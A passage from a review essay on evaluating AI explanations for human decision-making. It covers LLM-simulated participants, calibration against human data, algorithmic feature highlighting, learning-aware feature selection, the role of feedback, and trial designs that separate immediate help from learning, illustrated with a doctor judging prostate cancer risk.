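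In the teaching study, people were right 63.6 percent of the time after counterfactuals and 61.4 percent after causal explanations. A simulation could overstate both figures by 20 points and still rank the two kinds of explanation in the same order, but it would reverse the order if it overstated the causal figure by 3 points more than the counterfactual one.

The language models tended to agree with people more often when the difference measured in people was larger. This is a problem for research on explanations, where differences are often as small as the average benefit Haag found. For a simulation to rank two explanations that differ so little correctly, its errors would have to be almost identical for both.

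### Right order, wrong size

Wang and Hu (2026) tested effect sizes directly in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* They replicated part of Rel-A.I., a study in which 50 people saw the start of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on the full answer or look it up themselves. The published results give 15 reliance rates, one for each combination of five topics and three levels of certainty.

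The best simulation used Mistral Small, and its reliance rates were wrong by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of the differences between subjects were wrong by 8.3 points. Wang and Hu calculate that repeating the study with another 50 people would give an error of about 3.5 points. Assuming that the subject makes no difference gives an error of 4.6 points, so researchers would have estimated these differences more accurately without the simulation.

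The 15 reliance rates for a larger language model, Qwen 72B, were in a similar order to people's, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but some differed greatly in size. When the AI sounded certain, people relied on it 90.1 percent of the time for mathematics and 83.3 percent for law, compared with 55.2 and 1.8 percent for Qwen 72B. Much of the correlation probably comes from the obvious fact that "I'm certain" inspires more reliance than "I'm not sure".

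Giving the language models personalities did not solve the problem. When Wang and Hu described eight kinds of user to Phi 3.5 mini, the error in its reliance rates fell from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but the error in its differences between subjects rose from 10.3 to 17.2.

These failures may not apply to the newest systems, because Wang and Hu tested only open language models with up to 72 billion parameters. They also had to guess which wording went with which question, and the task involved partial answers instead of explanations. Rel-A.I. had not released individual decisions, so the replication could not test predictions about individuals. For explained advice, the closest evidence on such predictions is still Li, Lu and Yin's framework, which did no better than an ordinary logistic regression when people saw only an explanation. CoAX and CoXAM also describe individuals, but their reported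 fits come largely from the same answers the researchers used to set their parameters.

Explanations often depend on exact wording, and a simulated person may not respond to wording changes as a real one would. Kenny and colleagues replaced a few words in their teaching prompts with synonyms, and GPT-5 mini's usual answer changed in only two of 150 cases. That stability is desirable when the meaning stays the same. But in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small changes that greatly altered the meaning, and language models' answers diverged from people's. This was true even of Centaur, a language model trained further on data from psychology experiments. A simulated doctor might therefore miss the difference between "the scan raised the score" and "the scan barely raised the score".

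### Exploring with simulations and correcting them with people

An unreliable simulation can still be useful if people check its suggestions. Hullman and colleagues distinguish exploratory research, which looks for ideas worth testing, from confirmatory research, which is meant to establish that an effect is real. In exploratory work, a team might test 50 displays on simulated doctors, then test the best five on real ones. The main risk is that the simulation leads the team to discard a good display. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes another exploratory use, in which researchers use simulated participants to find faults in a study before real participants take part.

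Confirmatory research needs more than a record of simulated results resembling human ones. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 published experiments, in which language models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but the models also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant with people. Since many explanations have little or no effect on decisions, a simulated study could easily report a benefit that does not exist.

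To replace people with a language model without any correction, researchers would need to show that the model had not learned from the kinds of questions in the study and that its errors did not distort the effect they wanted to measure. Hullman and colleagues observe that researchers who could be confident of the second point would no longer need the simulation.

Statistical calibration drops the assumption that people and simulations are interchangeable. Researchers collect simulated decisions for many cases and human decisions for a random sample of them, then use the sample to estimate the simulation's error. In its simplest form,

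corrected average = simulated average for all cases + average of (human − simulated) for the shared cases

Suppose simulated doctors assess 80 percent of patients correctly when using a new chart and 70 percent when using the standard one. On the patients that both real and simulated doctors assessed, the real doctors score 7 points lower than the simulated ones with the new chart and 2 points lower with the standard one. Subtracting these gaps gives corrected figures of 73 and 68 percent, so the estimated benefit of the new chart falls from 10 points to 5.

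The correction saves money only if the simulation closely matches people. If doctors are right 70 percent of the time, the variance in whether a decision is correct is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the real and simulated doctors are both right or both wrong on 90 percent of patients, the difference between them has a variance of about 0.10. With plenty of simulated cases, researchers would then need about half as many human decisions for the same precision. If they match on only 70 percent, the variance is about 0.30, and this simple correction is less precise than ignoring the simulation.

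The example also shows that the correction needs human data for each display, because the simulation's error was larger with the new chart. A team cannot assume that the error measured with students on an old chart will be the same with specialists on a new one.

### Predictions made before the doctors decide

Wang and Hu, like Kenny and colleagues, compared language models with results that were already public and might have been in the models' training data. To reduce this risk, Kenny and colleagues replaced a well-known formula for blood alcohol with an invented rule. They also found that GPT-4o could not reliably recall the published film ratings, but this does not prove that the ratings had no influence. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared language models with human participants. Only one of those studies tested predictions about new scenarios.

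In a more convincing test, researchers would publish the simulation, its exact instructions and its forecasts for a set of new displays and patients before recruiting any doctors. The forecasts would include the ranking of the displays, the size of each difference with a margin of error, and the decisions of individual doctors, predicted from earlier cases those doctors had judged. The doctors would then see the AI's advice with one of the displays or with no explanation.

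Each forecast needs to be compared with a simple baseline. The predicted order should be more accurate than the order that experienced designers expect, and the predicted differences should be closer to the truth than assuming no difference. For individuals, the simulation should predict decisions better than a rule such as "she accepts every score above 50 percent". Researchers could also ask the doctors to judge some patients again later to find out how predictable their decisions are.

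If some doctors also knew about an infection missing from the record, the simulation would have to predict how much less they would rely on a score with a long PSA bar. The furniture study could not test anything like this because participants had to set aside what they knew about prices.

One successful forecast could be luck, especially with only a few displays. Researchers would need to repeat the test with different medical tasks and AI models, and publish the failures too. They could then estimate how large a predicted difference has to be before real doctors usually show a difference in the same direction, and test smaller predicted differences on people.

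## Better decisions now or a better decision-maker later?

A perfect simulation of the doctor might predict that one display leads to better biopsy decisions this month, while another makes her a better judge of patients by next year. Someone would still have to decide which result matters more. Any method that uses a human model needs an objective that reflects this choice, and changing the objective can change the explanation even if the human model stays the same. In Buçinca and colleagues' exercise study, for example, predicted foils improved the answers people later gave unaided but not the decisions they made with the AI's help.

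### What a reader infers from a highlight

One possible objective is to give the decision-maker an accurate picture of the case. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study software that does this by selecting facts. The software has access to every feature of a case, such as each entry in a patient's record, but shows the decision-maker only a few. She guesses the rest and decides without a prediction or recommendation from the software. Guo and Spiess see it as an advantage that she can combine the facts with her private information. They also see an advantage in her being able to check the facts, because the software only copies existing entries.

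Which features the software should show depends on what the reader infers from its selection. Suppose the software shows a patient's age and PSA but not his scan. A naive reader guesses the scan result from the age and PSA alone, as if the software had chosen those features without using the patient's data. A sophisticated reader knows the selection rule, so if the software always shows a suspicious scan, she concludes that this one is clear.

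In an example adapted from Guo and Spiess, each patient has a minor risk score of 0 or 1 and a major risk score of 0 or 9, and all four combinations are equally common. The software can show only one score. The reader estimates both, and her loss is the sum of the squared errors. The software shows the minor score if the two scores add up to an odd number, and the major score otherwise.

| Minor score | Major score | The software shows | Sophisticated reader's estimates | Naive reader's estimates |
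|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Major = 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Minor = 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 4.5 |
| 0 | 9 | Minor = 0 | 0 and 9 | 0 and 4.5 |
| 1 | 9 | Major = 9 | 1 and 9 | 0.5 and 9 |

The sophisticated reader gets both scores right every time, so no rule could serve her better. The naive reader misses the major score by 4.5 for half of the patients, and her average loss is 10.25. If the software always showed the major score, her loss would fall to 0.25, but the sophisticated reader's loss would rise to 0.25 because she could no longer infer the minor score. Guo and Spiess show that the loss from designing for the wrong reader can be arbitrarily large in either direction.

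Doctors are unlikely to decode an odd-or-even rule, and the best rule for a sophisticated reader is also hard to compute. Guo and Spiess prove that the problem is NP-hard even when the software can show only one feature, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. For a naive reader, a computer can try every permitted selection for each patient, which means 13,288 selections with 43 features and a limit of three. Guo and Spiess recommend designing for the naive reader, because a sophisticated reader who knows the rule and how common each combination of features is will do at least as well under any rule.

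### Why ten features beat forty-three

Guo and Spiess tried this on survey data about 1,521 homes around Minneapolis, with a simulated naive reader. Half of the reader's loss came from errors about a home's market value and half from errors about its other features. The software could not show the market value itself. A reader who saw nothing would have a loss of 1.

| Features shown | Same features for every home | Features chosen for each home |
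|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| All 43 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Choosing features for each home helped a great deal, and ten chosen features led to better estimates than the full list. Guo and Spiess explain that some features make the reader's estimate worse. But the software could identify those features only because it had each home's value and chose whatever moved the reader's estimate towards it. The selection therefore revealed part of the answer, as the explanations in Shu and colleagues' experiment may have done. Hospital software would not have the true diagnosis when a patient is being assessed for cancer. If it selected features in this way, it would steer a naive doctor towards the AI model's estimate, even when that estimate was wrong.

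Guo and Spiess chose to weight market value and other features equally. A lender might care only about the value, while a family might care more about the rooms, and the software could select different features for each. They assume that the designer and the reader want the same thing, but acknowledge that a designer with other aims could leave out relevant facts.

### Choosing what the doctor will learn

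The simulated home buyer never gets better at judging homes. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) studies a person who improves with practice. Here too, software chooses which features the person sees, but the person may misjudge how much each one matters.

The outcome is a weighted sum of features, each measured on a standard scale with an average of zero. Feature i has a true weight aᵢ, and the doctor believes that the weight is hᵢ. If she doesn't see the feature, her expected squared error includes aᵢ². If she does see it, that part of the error becomes (aᵢ − hᵢ)². Showing the feature therefore reduces her error by

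aᵢ² − (aᵢ − hᵢ)²

The first term measures how informative the feature is, and the second measures how badly she misreads it. Showing her a feature can do harm. For example, if its true weight is 0.3 and she believes it is 0.8, seeing it adds 0.16 to her error.

Each time she sees a feature, her belief about its weight moves closer to the truth. In the simplest version, the gap shrinks to a fraction w of its previous size, so a smaller w means faster learning. Noti and colleagues give an example with two features, of which the software can show one. Call them a new blood marker and the familiar PSA test. The marker's true weight is 1, but the doctor starts at −0.5, so she reads it backwards. PSA's true weight is 0.4, and she starts at 0.75. If w is 0.5, her expected error changes as follows.

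| Patient | Software always shows the marker | Software always shows PSA |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.41 | 1.12 |
| Second | 0.72 | 1.03 |
| Third | 0.30 | 1.01 |
| Fourth | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| After long practice | 0.16 | 1.00 |

PSA is much better for the first patient, and the marker is better for every patient after that. If all patients count equally, the marker's total error is lower once there are four or more patients.

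The organisation that deploys the software decides how to weigh these patients by setting its patience, δ, a number between 0 and 1. Each patient counts δ times as much as the one before. Write I for the difference in informativeness, 1² − 0.4² = 0.84, and D for the difference in initial misreading, 1.5² − 0.35² = 2.13. The marker is the better choice if

δ ≥ (D − I) / (D − w²I)

Patience can also represent the chance that the doctor keeps using the software after each patient. The last column below shows the resulting average number of patients she would see with the software.

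| How fast the doctor learns | Patience needed to prefer the marker | Average number of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Fully after one patient (w = 0) | 0.61 | 2.5 |
| Halves the gap each time (w = 0.5) | 0.67 | 3 |
| Closes a tenth of the gap each time (w = 0.9) | 0.89 | 9 |

Noti and colleagues prove that, for any plan that starts with PSA and introduces the marker later, some plan that never switches is at least as good. The doctor learns nothing about the marker from seeing PSA today, so she would lose just as much by learning the marker tomorrow, while PSA will have become slightly more useful to her. So if waiting is worthwhile today, it will be worthwhile every day. The proof assumes that all decisions have the same stakes apart from the discount. A doctor who sees both emergencies and routine patients might do better with PSA for the emergencies and the marker for the rest.

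A wrong model of the human can lead the software to the wrong choice. Suppose patience is 0.8 and the software assumes that the doctor halves the gap each time, when in fact she closes only a tenth of it. The software will choose the marker, and her total discounted error will be about a third higher than if it had chosen PSA. Noti and colleagues show that misjudging her learning speed matters most when she starts far from the truth. If she already reads a feature almost correctly, she has little left to learn about it.

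The analysis is mathematical, with no human participants. It assumes that people learn a feature's true weight by seeing it often enough, but does not specify what feedback they get. A doctor who sees the new marker every day but never finds out which patients had cancer may stay wrong about its weight indefinitely.

### Feedback and explanations together

Few experiments tell participants the correct answer after each case. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis and recorded whether participants could learn. Participants typically completed one session of about 30 cases, without practice or feedback. Only ten papers included conditions in which they were given the correct answer after each case.

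Berger and colleagues then estimated the effect size, g, with and without feedback. A positive value means complementary performance. The brackets contain 95 percent credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

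Among studies with explanations, the estimated difference between feedback and no feedback was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. The evidence was calculated to be 21 to 1 in favour of a relationship between feedback and performance. Among studies without explanations, the analysis found no evidence of such a relationship. One plausible reason is that an explanation shows which features the AI used and feedback shows whether using them led to the right answer, so after enough cases a person could learn when to trust the AI.

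Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations are useful for complementary performance only when people can learn from feedback. Their data cannot establish this, because no study randomly varied whether people got feedback. The ten papers with feedback may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to learning. For instance, if they tended to use tasks at which people were better than the AI, they would probably have found better joint performance anyway, as the original meta-analysis did for such tasks. The interval for explanations with feedback also includes zero, so complementary performance is likely but not certain even in that group.

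The comparison also does not show that anyone learned. Only three of the ten papers reported how people's use of the AI changed from case to case, and the effect sizes measure performance while the AI was available. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly. Such an experiment would need four groups (explanations, feedback, both, or neither) and a final test without the AI.

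Feedback is also less consistent in a hospital than in a laboratory. The doctor learns within days that a biopsy was needless but may not learn of a missed cancer for years, so her trust in the AI may adjust to needless biopsies and not to missed cancers.

### Separating help from learning

A standard experiment gives one group the AI throughout and another group no AI. The difference between the groups combines the AI's help with the current case and whatever people have learned from using it on earlier cases, including bad habits. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that separate the two. The following invented results are for one day late in a long trial.

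| Group | AI on earlier days | AI today | Correct decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never assisted | No | No | 70 |
| Just started | No | Yes | 76 |
| Always assisted | Yes | Yes | 74 |
| Just stopped | Yes | No | 66 |

The global effect is the difference between always having the AI and never having it, here +4 points. It is the sum of an immediate effect of +6, from using the AI for the first time today, and a habituation effect of −2, from having used it before. The skilling effect is the difference between doctors who have just lost the AI and doctors who never had it. Here it is −4, so using the AI has made doctors worse at working alone. This effect excludes ordinary improvement with practice, because the doctors who never had the AI have also been making decisions. A standard experiment would measure only the 4-point gain.

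Many trials instead randomise each decision, so that every doctor has the AI for some patients and not for others. This design needs fewer doctors but mixes the effects in another way. Suppose doctors who have never used the AI are right 70 percent of the time. The doctors in the trial have learned from its explanations, and are right 75 percent of the time without it and 78 percent with it. Comparing their assisted and unassisted decisions gives a benefit of 3 points, although the AI has improved their assisted decisions by 8. Wang and Baiocchi prove that this comparison is biased whenever results steadily improve or worsen with the number of earlier decisions made with the AI.

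They propose a "stepped double wedge" design. Researchers randomly assign each doctor to have the AI throughout, never have it, gain it partway through, or lose it partway through. The doctors who gain or lose it do so at staggered times, so a trial with five periods has ten groups. In every period after the first, some doctors have just gained the AI and others have just lost it, so researchers can estimate all four effects.

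This design requires a larger trial, because only some of the doctors contribute to the estimate of the global effect at any given time. It also assumes that nobody updates the AI model during the trial and that doctors are unaffected by whether their colleagues have the AI, which may be false on a ward where residents swap advice. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over time.

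The design measures the effect of assistance as a whole. To isolate the effect of explanations, researchers could run it with two versions of the software, one that shows only the score and one that adds the explanation. If doctors who had just lost the version with explanations did better than doctors who had just lost the score-only version, the explanations would have taught them something they could use without them.

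A long trial could also prevent a hospital from rejecting a good display too soon. The blood marker in Noti and colleagues' example has a harmful immediate effect and a beneficial habituation effect. A trial that ended after three patients would favour PSA. When the two effects oppose each other in this way, Wang and Baiocchi suggest training people in realistic sessions before they use the AI for actual decisions, or redesigning the screen to make it easier to learn.

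### Who sets the objective, and who pays for it

The case for immediate accuracy is strong when mistakes do serious harm. In the marker example, the first patient faces more than twice the expected error so that later patients can benefit. He gains nothing from what the doctor learns, and he may not know he is contributing to it. Noti and colleagues write that in an emergency it may be best to rely on what the doctor already understands, even if she could learn more.

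Doctors' own skill matters a lot when they have to catch the AI's mistakes or sometimes work without it. Suppose doctors are right 88 percent of the time with display A and 86 percent with display B. After a year, those who used A are right 70 percent of the time without the AI, and those who used B are right 78 percent of the time. Display B is better overall if doctors make more than a fifth of their decisions without the AI. On these figures, a hospital whose software is always available would choose A, unless it expected the AI model to become less reliable, for instance after a change of scanner.

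Training a doctor on past patients with known outcomes can ease the conflict, although it takes up her time. She makes her early mistakes on closed cases, where they can't harm patients, and gets feedback on every case, including those in which she would not have ordered a biopsy.

In most of the work described so far, the decision-maker does not set the objective. Li and Yin's software steers people towards whatever decision its operator chooses. In Noti and colleagues' analysis, the organisation that deploys the software sets its patience, and the doctor may order the tests the software selects because an insurer will pay only if she does. They point out that choosing information to fit her understanding can look like simplification or manipulation. This seems more troubling when it leads her to order costly or invasive tests that are less informative than the alternatives. Miller's evaluative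 AI gives the decision-maker more control because she picks the hypothesis, but she still doesn't choose how much accuracy to give up now in order to learn.

The doctor may well have a view on how to balance her decisions now against her learning. A resident with decades of practice ahead has more to gain from learning the marker than a locum covering a weekend. The hospital's interests can differ from both. If its residents usually leave after two years, it has a reason to set the software to give less weight to their later decisions, although their future patients elsewhere would benefit from what they had learned.
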